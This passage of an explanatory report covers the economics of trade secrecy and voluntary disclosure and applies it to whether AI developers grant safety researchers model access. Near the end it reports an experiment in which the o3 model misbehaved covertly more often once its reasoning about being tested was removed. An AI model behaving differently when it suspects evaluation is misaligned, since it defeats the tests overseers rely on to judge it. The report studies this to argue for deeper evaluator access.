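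Teece's earlier paper also describes how firms sell the use of a technology without revealing it. Companies that license petrochemical processes often supply the catalyst (the substance that speeds up the reaction) themselves. A customer who analyses the catalyst still cannot work out how to make it, and the licensor can cut off the supply if the customer breaks the contract. A developer that sells answers through an API can similarly cut off a customer's access.

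### How firms protect their innovations

Most of the evidence on how firms protect innovations comes from surveys. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research executives in 130 lines of business in American manufacturing. The executives described what was typical of their industry and rated each means of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The table gives the average ratings.

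| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time (getting there first) | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve (cutting costs through experience) | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |

The executives thought being ahead protected a firm better than any legal right. They rated secrecy above patents for processes and below patents for products. Ratings of secrecy for processes tended to rise and fall with ratings of lead time and the learning curve, which makes sense if firms use secrecy to prolong a lead. A firm that is ahead may need to hide its current method only until it has a better one.

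The drug industry was the only heavily sampled industry in which most executives rated product patents above every other means of protection. Levin and colleagues think patents work well for chemicals because anyone can check whether two molecules are identical. It is much harder to show that parts of two complicated machines do the same job in substantially the same way. Computer makers rated patents at only 3.3 for processes and 3.4 for products.

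These ratings are opinions, so one executive's 5 may be another's 4. The overall ranking still held up when the researchers averaged the answers in different ways. The sample also left out companies without publicly traded securities, which include most start-ups.

Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 manufacturing research laboratories in 1994 and concluded, in results published in 2000, that secrecy had become the most effective means of protection overall. Levine and Sichelman cite the answers from makers of computing and communications hardware, who reported that patents effectively protected about a quarter of their product innovations and secrecy about half. The size of the rise for secrecy since the 1980s is uncertain because the question differed between the two surveys, though the rise appears large.

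Levine and Sichelman's own data come from a 2008 survey of 1,332 American technology companies, none more than about ten years old. Only about 12% of the companies contacted replied, although they were similar in age and size to those that did not. On a scale from 1 to 4, biotechnology companies rated secrecy 3.16, which was not statistically different from their ratings for patents and being first to market. Software companies rated secrecy above patents, but below copyright and capabilities such as marketing, and well below being first to market. The survey asked about "secrecy" in general, so the answers cover passwords and other technical measures as well as legal protection.

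Levine and Sichelman attribute the low rating for software to the ease of reverse engineering. The result may not apply well to closed AI models, because their users never receive a copy of the program. In this respect, a developer with a secret training method may be more like the biotechnology companies.

### Why processes stay hidden more often than products

A firm wants customers to see its new product, and rivals can buy one and take it apart. The firm has no such reason to show anyone how it makes the product. Levin and colleagues thought this was probably why secrecy protected processes better than products. The start-up survey found a similar difference. Among companies that had decided not to patent an invention, 41% of those with a process cited the adequacy of trade secrecy as a reason, compared with 34% of those with a product.

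*Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) gives a simple model of this reasoning. An invention has a visibility φ, from 0 (no outsider can observe it) to 1 (all outsiders can), and exclusive use of it is worth *v*.

- A patent is worth φ(1 + λ)*v*. The owner can enforce it only against copying that the owner can detect, so its value rises with visibility. λ stands for any extra benefit of holding a patent, such as reputation.
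- A secret is worth τ(1 − φ)*v*, where τ is the strength of trade secret protection, from 0 to 1. Its value falls with visibility, because rivals can lawfully copy what they can see.

The inventor patents when the patent is worth at least as much as the secret, which is when visibility φ ≥ τ/(1 + λ + τ). If trade secret protection is perfect (τ = 1) and patents bring no extra benefit (λ = 0), the threshold is one half. Stronger trade secret protection raises the threshold and should therefore lead to more secrecy, a prediction economists have tested against changes in state law.

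The commercial value *v* cancels out, so in this model a firm is no more likely to hide a valuable invention than a trivial one. The evidence conflicts. Ganglmair and Reimers report that most empirical studies link greater value to more patenting, while Levine and Sichelman cite several in which firms tended to keep their more important innovations secret.

If the model is right about visibility, patents mostly reveal what rivals could have found out anyway. Much may stay hidden. Ganglmair and Reimers cite a 1986 survey by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which suggests that firms keep about one in three patentable inventions secret when they have the choice. The visible product of a closed AI model is the text it produces. Most of what safety researchers want beyond that text is the kind of information that firms in other industries hide.

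### When silence is bad news

Secrecy about safety is harder to explain than secrecy about methods, because a firm whose product is safe would like people to know it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that every firm ends up disclosing what it knows about its product's quality if disclosure costs nothing, firms cannot lie, and customers know that the firms have the information.

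Suppose each firm has a safety quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the firm knows its own quality, so customers pay according to the quality they expect. If every firm stays silent, customers expect the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by publishing its results. Customers then realise that the remaining silent firms are all below 0.5, and expect 0.25 from them. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing, which lowers the expectation to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every firm with a quality above 0 gains by disclosing, and customers assume that any silent firm has a quality of 0.

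In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting theorist, showed that a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. The cost could be a proprietary cost, meaning the profit a firm loses because rivals learn from what it discloses. Let disclosure cost *c*, and let *t* be the quality above which firms disclose:

1. Silent firms have qualities between 0 and *t*, so customers expect *t*/2 from them.
2. A firm with quality *t* gets *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it does not.
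3. Such a firm must be indifferent, since firms just above it disclose and firms just below it do not. So *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosure (*c*) | Quality above which firms disclose (2*c*) | Share of firms that disclose | Quality customers expect from a silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 0.5 |

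If disclosure costs more than 0.5, no firm discloses, because even a perfect firm would be left with less than the 0.5 it gets by staying silent.

If disclosure costs 0.3, a firm with a quality of 0.55 stays silent because customers underrate it by only 0.25. A firm with a quality of 0.05 also stays silent, and customers overrate it by 0.25. Both firms can truthfully say that publishing their results would help their rivals, so an outsider cannot tell which one is also hiding poor results.

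Even firms with no commercial secrets to protect can stay silent, because customers cannot tell them apart from firms that have some. Suppose disclosure costs half the firms 0.3 and the other half nothing. If customers expect a quality of *m* from a silent firm, the firms with no cost disclose when their quality is above *m*, and the others disclose when it is above *m* + 0.3. For the expectation to be correct, *m* must equal the average quality of all the silent firms, so *m* is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. Roughly a fifth of the firms with no cost therefore stay silent, although all of them would disclose if customers could identify them. Anyone who can check whether a firm's claim of commercial harm is true can therefore put pressure on the firms that are only hiding bad results.

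Christina Zhu points out, in slides about Verrecchia's paper, that proprietary costs could also fall over time, and the threshold would then fall with them. A firm might therefore publish results about an old model that it would not have published when the model was new.

### Do the assumptions hold for safety?

The example assumes that customers know each firm has measured its own quality. In 1985 another accounting theorist, Ronald Dye, showed that firms can stay silent even when disclosure is free, if outsiders think they may have nothing to disclose. If disclosure is free in the example but a quarter of the firms have never run the tests, customers expect a silent firm's quality to be one third on average. Every firm that tested and scored below one third can then stay silent, and customers can't distinguish it from a firm that never tested. This is a realistic worry about AI because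 outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run.

The unravelling argument also assumes that firms can withhold results but cannot misstate them. A developer may be able to mislead without lying, by choosing which tests to run and how much effort to put into them. Unravelling works only if customers can trust what firms disclose, which may require someone outside the firm to check it.

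Disclosure also depends on customers caring about safety. If they care half as much as in the example, a firm gains half as much by revealing a good result, and the threshold rises from 2*c* to 4*c*. At a cost of 0.1, the share of firms that disclose falls from 80% to 60%. A dangerous model could harm many people who are not its customers, so the market gives the developer little reason to reassure them.

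The cost of disclosure may depend on how much the firm knows. A developer that knows far more than outsiders do may also have the most to lose by telling them. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) points out that the classic models treat private information and disclosure costs separately, and studies what happens when they rise together. If quality in the example ranges from 0 to *s* instead of from 0 to 1, the share of firms that disclose is 1 − 2*c*/*s*, where *c* is the cost of disclosure. If that cost is fixed, a wider range leads to more disclosure, because good firms have more to gain by standing out. But if the cost rises faster than the range, disclosure falls.

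Finally, the example assumes that the firm discloses to everyone at once. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, notes that models of this type usually treat the market as a single representative consumer of information. A real developer has customers, who might reward good results, and rivals, who might exploit the details. Controlled sharing can inform customers without giving rivals the details. If an evaluator examined the details in confidence and published only a verdict, the cost of disclosure in the example might fall from 0.3 to 0.1, which would raise the share of firms that disclose from 40% to 80%.

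These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Verrecchia wrote that the field had no unifying theory, only many highly stylised models that each explain a small part of disclosure. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2024) reviews the evidence on the central assumption, that disclosure harms the firm, and this evidence is mixed. In one study, firms became more profitable when they had to disclose less about their costs. Another found that disclosure can guide new rivals into a market. A third found that when firms had to publish their financial statements, profitability and innovation fell at small firms and rose at larger ones.

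### Openness by choice

Some firms publish valuable technology when no law requires it. In 2006 the management scholar Joachim Henkel described how companies handled embedded Linux, versions of the open-source Linux operating system that run inside devices. Many companies that adapted the software published much of their own code, more than its licence required, and received informal development help from other firms. They withheld code that gave their products a competitive advantage. Henkel called this combination of publishing and withholding "selective revealing".

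Teece's account suggests that a device maker gains by disclosing the software inside its devices, because it earns its money from the devices and benefits when other people improve the software. It would lose by publishing the one feature that makes customers choose its device over a competitor's.

Boot and Vladimirov list large companies that openly share research or technology, including Pfizer, IBM, Microsoft and Tesla. These companies often say they want to spread their technology or agree on industry standards. In Boot and Vladimirov's theory, disclosure also has the less obvious benefit of helping rivals avoid direct competition. Other firms can see from a patent application where its owner's research is going, so they can work on something different without any explicit agreement.

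One test of the theory used a 1999 American law that made most patent applications public after 18 months, whether or not the patent office granted a patent. Afterwards, the firms that the law affected most wrote more about cooperation, relative to competition, in their annual reports, and they charged higher markups. But some firms, mainly those with moderately promising breakthrough projects, patented less and relied more on trade secrecy. Counting words in annual reports is a rough way to measure cooperation, though the measure also rose, as one would expect, where the government had closed antitrust offices. The higher markups suggest that customers may not benefit from openness that helps firms.

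When a firm reveals information selectively, the volume of its safety publications is a poor measure of its openness. A developer may gain by publishing a test that other companies adopt, or results that reassure customers. It has less reason to publish the training details and failed tests that would let outsiders check those results.

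## Does stronger legal protection make firms more open or more secretive?

American lawmakers have strengthened trade secret protection several times since 1980, and courts in some states have done the same. Economists have compared what firms disclosed before and after these changes, and in states that did and did not change their law. In theory, a firm that can sue anyone who steals its secrets might feel safe telling more people about them, or it might conclude that secrecy now serves it better than publication. Most of the studies suggest that stronger protection makes firms more secretive. But nearly all of them measure what firms tell the public, while the case for more openness is mainly about what firms tell their business partners.

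### Why protection might make firms more open

In 1970 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on aerial photographs of a half-built du Pont chemical plant. A competitor had paid for the photographs, which could have revealed a secret process. Flying over the site was legal, but the court held that the photographers had obtained a trade secret improperly. It noted that du Pont could have hidden the work only by putting up a temporary roof, at "enormous expense".

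*The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (Lemley, 2008) uses this case to argue that trade secret law makes firms more open, even though it protects only secrets. Without the law, du Pont might well have spent money on a roof that did nothing except keep the secret. Firms also have to pay for physical protection in advance, for every secret, whereas they pay for a lawsuit only when someone steals one. Lemley admits that a single fence can guard many secrets cheaply. But physical barriers are little help once a firm has to tell outsiders its secrets.

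Physical secrecy also limits whom a firm can work with. Makers of breakfast cereals get little legal protection for new recipes, so they develop them in their own machine shops instead of hiring specialists who would probably do it better. Lemley considers this the most important drawback of weak protection, because it slows the improvement and sale of new inventions.

The law can also ease Arrow's paradox, in which a buyer cannot value a secret without learning it. Buyers are often reluctant to sign a confidentiality agreement before they know what they are promising not to use, and venture capitalists are notorious for refusing. Trade secret law can protect the seller even without a signed agreement, because a court may infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances. A court did so in 1953 after two companies discussed the sale of a business without signing anything.

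Lemley was building on *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (Friedman, Landes and Posner, 1991), which argues that the law should protect secrets only where enforcement costs less than secrecy does. The paper also explains why a sensible inventor might not seek a patent. The invention may be worth less than the cost of applying, it may take rivals longer to reproduce than a patent would last, or it may not qualify for a patent even though others would need years to match it.

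Friedman and colleagues conceded that patents reveal socially valuable information and trade secrets do not. They doubted that society lost very much from this secrecy, partly because, as the law then stood, a later inventor could patent the same idea and stop the inventor who had kept it secret from using it. Besen and Raskind (1991) were less sure that the law worked so efficiently, and thought that only more evidence could settle the question.

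Trade secret law cannot replace all of a firm's own precautions, which is a difficulty for Lemley's argument. The legal scholar Douglas Lichtman points out that the law protects a secret only if the firm has taken its own steps to guard it. Another legal scholar, Robert Bone, raised a second difficulty, which is that contract law and other general rules might provide most of the same protection. Lemley replies that a contract binds only the people who sign it, whereas trade secret law also applies to hackers, spies and anyone who knowingly receives a stolen secret.

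### Why protection might make firms more secretive

Ganglmair and Reimers's model of visibility predicts the opposite. In the model, inventors patent an invention only if its visibility is above a threshold, and stronger trade secret protection raises that threshold. If patents bring no extra benefit and the strength of protection rises from 0.5 to 1, the threshold rises from one third to one half, and inventors stop patenting inventions whose visibility is between those values.

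The effect should be larger for processes than for products, because processes are less visible to outsiders. Suppose visibility is spread evenly over the ranges Ganglmair and Reimers use in a simulation, 0 to 0.75 for processes and 0.25 to 1 for products. As the threshold rises from one third to one half, the share of processes that inventors patent falls from 56% to 33%, a drop of two fifths. The share of products they patent falls from 89% to 67%, a drop of one quarter.

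But stronger trade secret law can also make firms more secretive. *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) models a product that combines several technologies, which a rival can copy only by getting around every patent and uncovering every secret. For each technology, the firm chooses between a patent and secrecy. If a rival has a 50% chance of inventing around the patent and a 60% chance of uncovering the secret, the patent protects better, though it also costs more. If a stronger law cuts the chance of losing the secret to 40%, the firm should keep the technology secret.

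But the stronger law also makes products more profitable, so the firm brings more of them to market. It will patent some of the technologies in these additional products. The total number of patents could therefore rise or fall, and only data can show which.

### Patents after the Uniform Trade Secrets Act

A national commission published the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, in 1979. States adopted it at different times over the next four decades, which provided a test of how stronger protection affects firms' openness. The Act generally widened protection. In many states, for example, a business no longer had to use a secret continuously to keep its protection, and acquiring a secret improperly became unlawful even if nobody went on to use it.

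Png scored the strength of each state's law from 0 to 1, then followed 793 listed companies from 1984 to 1999 (7,291 company-years). Because companies often do research in several states, Png gave each one the average score of the states where it had research facilities. The average strengthening of the law was associated with 38.6% fewer patent applications a year later.

That figure depends heavily on the method. States might have adopted the act for reasons that also affected patenting, so Png used the timing of three other uniform laws as instrumental variables. Those laws dealt with the definition of death, the registration of federal liens and fraudulent transfers of property. They have nothing to do with invention, but states tended to adopt them at around the same time as the trade secrets act, so any link between their timing and patenting should run through that act.

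Without this technique, the estimated fall is only 6.9% and is not statistically significant. Png prefers the larger estimate because it is better evidence of cause and effect. However, the larger estimate gives more weight to companies in states such as Illinois, where several of the laws came close together, and less to those in California.

The estimates also shrink over time. The *p*-value in the table is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the law had no effect.

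| Years after the change in the law | Estimated change in patent applications | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −38.6% | 0.045 |
| 2 | −33.3% | 0.087 |
| 3 | −24.6% | 0.170 |
| 4 | −13.3% | 0.382 |
| 5 | −5.8% | 0.621 |

This pattern fits Png's theory, because a company can stop applying for patents immediately but needs years to bring out new products. The later estimates are very imprecise, though, so a lasting fall is also possible.

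The effect varied widely between companies. Patenting fell by 70% in states that only weakly enforced agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, but by 1% in states that enforced them strongly. This makes sense if the two kinds of law serve a similar purpose, since a company that can already stop its engineers from leaving for a rival gains less from better trade secret protection. The fall was also larger among companies with high profit margins and those that spent a lot on research.

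In pharmaceuticals, patenting rose by about 25%, though this estimate comes from only 28 companies. Chemists can work out what is in a drug by analysing it, and rivals find drug patents hard to invent around, so drug companies had little reason to replace patents with secrecy. Png suggests that the law instead led them to sell more products.

Ganglmair and Reimers tested the prediction about processes on a much larger dataset of 1,451,311 patents with priority dates (usually the date of the first application) between 1976 and 2008. They included a patent only if all its American inventors and owners were in one state, so that a single state's law probably governed the decision to apply. They counted a patent as a process patent if at least one of its independent claims covered a process.

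Comparing patents within the same field of technology, the researchers estimated that adopting the act reduced process patents by about 5% and product patents by 0.6%. The fall in product patents was too small to distinguish from zero. A statistical model better suited to small counts gave larger falls for both, and the fall was again larger for process patents. When the researchers pretended that each state had adopted the act one to four years earlier than it did, the effect on the share of process patents disappeared, which suggests that the original result did not simply reflect an existing trend.

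The study's main weakness is that nobody can count secret inventions. A missing patent might mean that a firm hid an invention or that it never made one. Png's other work found that the act increased research spending at larger companies and in high-technology industries, so inventions may have increased even as patents fell. Ganglmair and Reimers leave open whether the additional inventions made up for the lost disclosure.

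The two studies also seem to disagree about electronics, but both could be right because they measured different things. Png counted all patents and found one of the largest falls in patenting among makers of electronic components, including semiconductors. In this part of their work, Ganglmair and Reimers measured process patents as a share of all patents. They found no significant effect in complex technologies such as semiconductors and telecommunications, which make up 73% of the patents they studied. If electronics firms cut process patents and other patents by the same proportion, the total would fall but the share would not change.

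The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, since a fall of 38.6% is still hard to reconcile with one of a few percent. Ganglmair and Reimers report that their results become stronger when they use Png's technique, so the difference in method probably explains some of the gap.

Having fewer patents may not greatly reduce what the public learns. Lemley argues that patents teach engineers very little. Many companies discourage their staff from reading them, because knowing about a patent can make a later infringement more costly. In one survey, 67% of intellectual property managers disagreed that their company always searched for patents before starting a development project. Ganglmair and Reimers accept some of this criticism but cite several studies in which inventors did use patents as a source of information.

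Some legal scholars also dispute the premise of this research because they think the uniform act narrowed protection compared with the older case law (Hussinger 2026, *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*). If they are right, Png's scores, which both studies use, may measure the wrong thing.

Hussinger's own study looks at the federal act of 2016. The act took effect in every state at once, so Hussinger compared industries instead of states. The data cover 7,590 listed firms from 2011 to 2023 and record whether each firm mentioned trade secrets in its annual report. After the act, mentions rose fastest in industries where they had already been common. A firm's chance of mentioning trade secrets rose by about two percentage points more in an industry where the earlier share of firms mentioning them was ten points higher.

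Patent applications did not change significantly. Hussinger takes this as reassurance that the study measures a change in trade secrecy rather than a wider trend. But if firms had been replacing patents with secrets, as Png's results suggest, patent applications should have fallen. It is also unclear whether a firm that starts to mention trade secrets has more of them or is just following its lawyers' advice.

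### When employees cannot take secrets to a rival

Departing employees take many trade secrets with them. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward-looking financial information* (Li and Li, 2020) cites a count in which more than 75% of trade secret cases in state courts involve a current or former employee. Some state courts have responded with the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets an employer stop an employee from working for a competitor on the ground that the employee would inevitably reveal secrets there.

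PepsiCo used this argument against William Redmond, an employee who had moved to Quaker. In 1995 the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld an order that kept him from working on the pricing, marketing and distribution of Quaker's drinks. *Protection of trade secrets and capital structure decisions* (Klasa, Ortiz-Molina and colleagues, 2015) found that the doctrine makes rivals less likely to get hold of a firm's secrets.

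Courts in different states adopted the doctrine at different times. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) uses these differences to study how the doctrine affected whether firms named their customers in public filings. This measure is narrow, but there are good reasons to use it. A firm knows who its customers are, so it can't be leaving out their names because it has nothing to report. The names also matter more to competitors than to investors.

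Earlier studies often looked at whether firms published the profits of each part of their business. A firm that withholds those figures might be hiding a very profitable division from competitors or a failing one from shareholders. Looking at whether firms disclose their customers' names largely avoids this ambiguity.

The study covered over 28,000 firm-years between 1994 and 2010. After courts adopted the doctrine, firms disclosed less about who their customers were. The effect was stronger in more volatile industries, in industries that new competitors could easily enter, and among firms that depended less on outside finance. The last result fits the idea that firms withhold less when they need to impress investors.

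Firms published less as their secrets became safer. Zhang explained why to Rebecca Tan of Singapore Management University. The doctrine closes one of the main ways a rival can learn a firm's secrets. The rival then has to rely more on what the firm publishes, so each published fact helps the rival more.

Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of learning a customer's name from someone it hires. If the firm publishes the name, that chance rises to 100%, a gain of 40 percentage points for the rival. If the doctrine cuts the chance of learning the name through hiring to 20%, publishing it gives the rival a gain of 80 points. The proprietary cost of publishing the name has doubled, even though the name is no more valuable than before.

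Other studies of the doctrine also found less disclosure. *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity* (2021) found that after courts in their states recognised the doctrine, firms put less proprietary information in their annual reports and their share prices reflected less firm-specific information. Callen, Fang and Zhang found in *Protection of proprietary information and financial reporting opacity* that financial reports became more opaque.

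These findings support one another less than they appear to, because all the studies rely on court rulings about the same doctrine. If something else changed in those states at the same time, it could have skewed all their results. Png also notes that some studies of the doctrine's effect on patents found more patents and others found fewer, depending on the sample and how the researchers classified the law.

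Besides protecting secrets, the doctrine takes away some of an employee's other job prospects. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) studied the doctrine's effect on inventors, and Ganglmair and Reimers cite it as evidence that such protection can reduce innovation. Firms that publish less after a court adopts the doctrine may therefore do so partly because they have less to publish.

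### Some kinds of disclosure become cheaper

The same doctrine led firms to publish more of one kind of information, earnings forecasts. Li and Li studied forecasts from 1998 to 2011 and found that managers issued them more often, and looked further ahead, after courts in their firm's home state recognised the doctrine. The firm's shares also became easier to trade around the time of a forecast, which suggests that investors learned something useful from it.

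Li and Li explain this with soft drinks. A forecast may reveal that demand will grow, but a competitor also needs a good recipe to take advantage of the growth. If the doctrine protects the recipe, publishing the forecast does the firm less harm. The effect was significant among firms with large market shares but not among those with small ones, and it was greater in firms that did a lot of research.

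The earlier figures can illustrate why disclosure of forecasts and disclosure of customer names moved in opposite directions. Suppose a rival needs both the forecast and the recipe, and its chance of getting the recipe falls from 60% to 20%. If the firm publishes the forecast, the rival now has a 20% chance of having both instead of 60%, so the expected harm to the firm is a third of what it was. A customer's name, however, is useful to the rival on its own. Stronger protection therefore makes it more harmful for a firm to publish information that can substitute for a secret, and less harmful to publish information that is useful only together with one.

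Another possible explanation for the forecasts is that managers who cannot easily move to a competitor take more interest in their firm's long-term position and communicate differently as a result. Li and Li looked for signs of this in the age and tenure of chief executives and found nothing conclusive.

Glaeser (2018), in *The effects of proprietary information on corporate disclosure and transparency*, also found mixed effects. Glaeser used annual reports and later lawsuits to identify firms that relied on trade secrecy, and also used the spread of the uniform act as a test. When firms began to rely more on trade secrecy, they disclosed less proprietary information and volunteered more information of other kinds, but they became less transparent overall.

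Firms choose when to rely on secrecy, so a firm that was already becoming less open might have adopted it for that reason. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act helps with this problem because individual firms did not decide when their state would adopt it. Glaeser's result also means that firms could publish more documents or pages while outsiders learned less of what they most wanted to know.

### Do firms share more in confidence?

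The studies of patents, annual reports and earnings forecasts cover only what firms disclose publicly. Lemley's argument is largely about what firms tell suppliers, possible buyers and new employees, who have a duty to keep it confidential. A firm could respond to a stronger law by naming fewer customers in its annual report while showing its suppliers more of its designs, and the studies would not detect what it showed the suppliers. Lemley could therefore be right about confidential sharing even if the law makes firms more secretive in public.

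Direct evidence on confidential sharing is hard to collect because firms rarely publish their agreements or record their decisions not to share information. Lemley's main evidence is a 1990 book by Robert Sherwood on business practices in Mexico and Brazil, where trade secret protection was weak and companies could not depend on the courts. Sherwood found that companies restricted information in ways that made them less efficient. Lemley's examples include companies that avoid outside manufacturers, build walls, hire armed guards, and employ relatives instead of better-qualified strangers.

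This is what Lemley's theory predicts, but it is weak evidence about trade secret law in particular. Companies that cannot depend on the courts will also worry about unpaid bills and broken contracts, and those worries alone could make them prefer relatives to strangers. The comparison is also weak evidence of what happens when a country with working courts somewhat strengthens its trade secret law, as the American states did.

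Gao, Wang and Yin (2022), in *The Benefits of Trade Secret Legal Protection*, used American data to test a different part of the argument, whether the inevitable disclosure doctrine let firms move money from guarding secrets to expanding their fixed capacity. The costs of a firm that did so would respond less to changes in its sales, and they found this pattern on average. The result fits Lemley's claim that law can replace a firm's own spending on secrecy. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the change in spending from how costs behaved, and it does not show whether the firms disclosed more to anyone.

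Evidence from company sales and licensing is mixed. *Money secrets*, by Castellaneta, Conti and Kacperczyk, points out that stronger protection could lower a company's price by leaving potential buyers with less information about it, or raise the price by keeping the company's secrets from rivals. Ganglmair and Reimers report that the study found a gain in value in industries where skilled workers often change jobs. Buyers there apparently cared more about keeping the secrets than about having less information, but a higher price does not show that the seller revealed more to them.

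Ganglmair and Reimers cite a study by Deepak Hegde and Hong Luo of a reform that shortened how long patent applications stayed secret. After the reform, firms took less time to agree licences. Publication helped them make private deals, probably because possible partners could see what was on offer before negotiating. This evidence concerns patents, whose owners keep their legal rights after they publish, so a firm that depends on secrecy cannot advertise in the same way.

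The legal changes are an imperfect test of Lemley's claim. The inevitable disclosure doctrine mainly restrains people who change jobs, and gives a firm little extra protection against a supplier that breaks a promise of confidentiality. The uniform act covers suppliers and other partners, so a better test would compare how many confidentiality agreements firms signed, and how much they revealed under them, before and after their state adopted the act.

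### What happens to outside scientists

Outside scientists, unlike business partners, often have nothing to offer in return for a secret, and researchers who study trade secrets have paid them less attention. Morten, a legal scholar, observes that earlier scholars mostly judged trade secrecy from the point of view of the companies that produce information. The most useful evidence about scientists comes from biology, where companies and universities have controlled both data and physical materials.

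In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams published a study of genes that the company Celera had sequenced before the public Human Genome Project reached them. Celera controlled the data mainly through contracts rather than patents. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research but could not share it, and companies had to negotiate a licence to make products from it. The restrictions on a gene lasted about two years at most, because they had no effect once the public project had sequenced it and released the data.

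Williams estimated that Celera's control reduced later scientific research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%, and the effect persisted after the restrictions ended. Academics had access throughout, so the conditions attached to access appear to have mattered. A scientist who hoped a discovery would lead to a diagnostic test, for example, had reason to choose a gene that came without conditions. Likewise, research on genetically engineered mice grew after academics gained easier terms for using them.

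One objection is that Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with. Williams partly addressed this by following individual genes as they moved into the public domain. The study also compares what happened with a world in which the same genes had always been public, so it does not show what would have happened if Celera had expected no control over its data and so had sequenced fewer genes or none.

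Patents on genes seem to have done less harm. In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had no important effect on later research. A patent application at least makes the sequence public, and the owner may never try to enforce the patent against a university.

John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen reached a similar conclusion in 2005 by asking American biomedical researchers what had held up their work. Only about 1% of the academics reported that a patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned one for that reason. Getting materials such as cell lines from other laboratories was a much greater problem. Those laboratories had refused nearly a fifth of the academics' most recent requests.

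These answers probably understate the effect of patents. Few of the researchers regularly checked whether a patent covered their work, and some may have avoided whole fields without thinking of it as a delay. But in the same survey, scientific competition, the cost of supplying the material and the supplier's commercial interests made a refusal more likely, while a patent on the material made little difference.

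To stop a scientist, a patent owner has to learn about the research and be willing to sue, while the holder of a cell line only has to decline to send it. A developer that keeps its model's weights on its own machines can likewise block research that requires them by declining to share them.

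## What do these findings predict for access to AI models?

Economists have studied how legal protection changes what manufacturers, drug companies and other listed firms disclose, but not how it changes the access AI developers give to safety researchers. The predictions below are therefore inferences from other industries, and the dollar figures are illustrative.

### The developer's decision as an inequality

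A developer that considers only its own interests should grant a researcher access when

*B* > *pL*(1 − *d*) + *F*

- *B* is the benefit of access to the developer, such as better testing and more trust from customers and regulators.
- *p* is the chance that the access leads to a leak.
- *L* is the developer's loss if there is a leak.
- *d* is the share of that loss that the law deters or recovers.
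- *F* is the expected cost of damaging findings, such as evidence that the model is dangerous.

Suppose access is worth $2 million to the developer and a leak would cost it $1 billion. If the chance of a leak is 0.5%, the expected cost is $5 million, so the developer refuses. The table shows how the decision changes with other numbers.

| Situation | Chance of a leak | Share of loss the law removes | Expected cost of a leak | Cost of findings | Decision |
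|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the law | 0.5% | 0% | $5 million | $0 | Refuse |
| Strong law | 0.5% | 70% | $1.5 million | $0 | Grant |
| Strong law, some damaging findings | 0.5% | 70% | $1.5 million | $1 million | Refuse |
| Technical protection instead of law | 0.05% | 0% | $0.5 million | $1 million | Grant |
| Both, but very damaging findings | 0.05% | 70% | $0.15 million | $2.5 million | Refuse |

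In the last row, the developer would refuse access even if a leak were impossible, because the findings alone would harm it more than giving access would benefit it.

Legal and technical protection can partly substitute for each other. A law that removes 70% of the loss from a leak saves the developer an expected $3.5 million when the chance of a leak is 0.5%, but only $350,000 when it is 0.05%. Better law should therefore matter most for the kinds of access that are hardest to secure.

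The share *d* combines deterrence and recovery. If the law deters half of all leaks and recovers 40% of the loss from the rest, it removes 70% of the expected loss (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). But a small evaluation group could never pay the $400 million that this recovery would require. If the developer could recover at most $10 million, the same deterrence would leave an expected cost of about $2.5 million, and the developer would refuse access. A court could also order a rival to stop using the secret, but only if the developer found out that the rival had it.

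The benefit of deeper access may be rising. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are becoming less reliable because models can tell when someone is testing them. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers removed passages from the o3 model's written reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary black-box access does not allow this kind of editing. Apollo carries out such evaluations and has an interest in deeper access, but the experiment supports its argument. A developer might still hesitate to grant deeper access because the test made the model look worse, so deeper access can raise both *B* and *F*.

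Much of the benefit of an outside evaluation also goes to people other than the developer. If an evaluation is worth $20 million to the public and $2 million to the developer, the developer will refuse access if allowing the evaluation would cost it $2.5 million.

Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic. Companies often agree to assessments that no law requires, and the paper infers that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. But most of those assessments used black-box access, where leaks are unlikely, so they are weak evidence of how developers weigh the risks of white-box access.

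### What three legal changes would do

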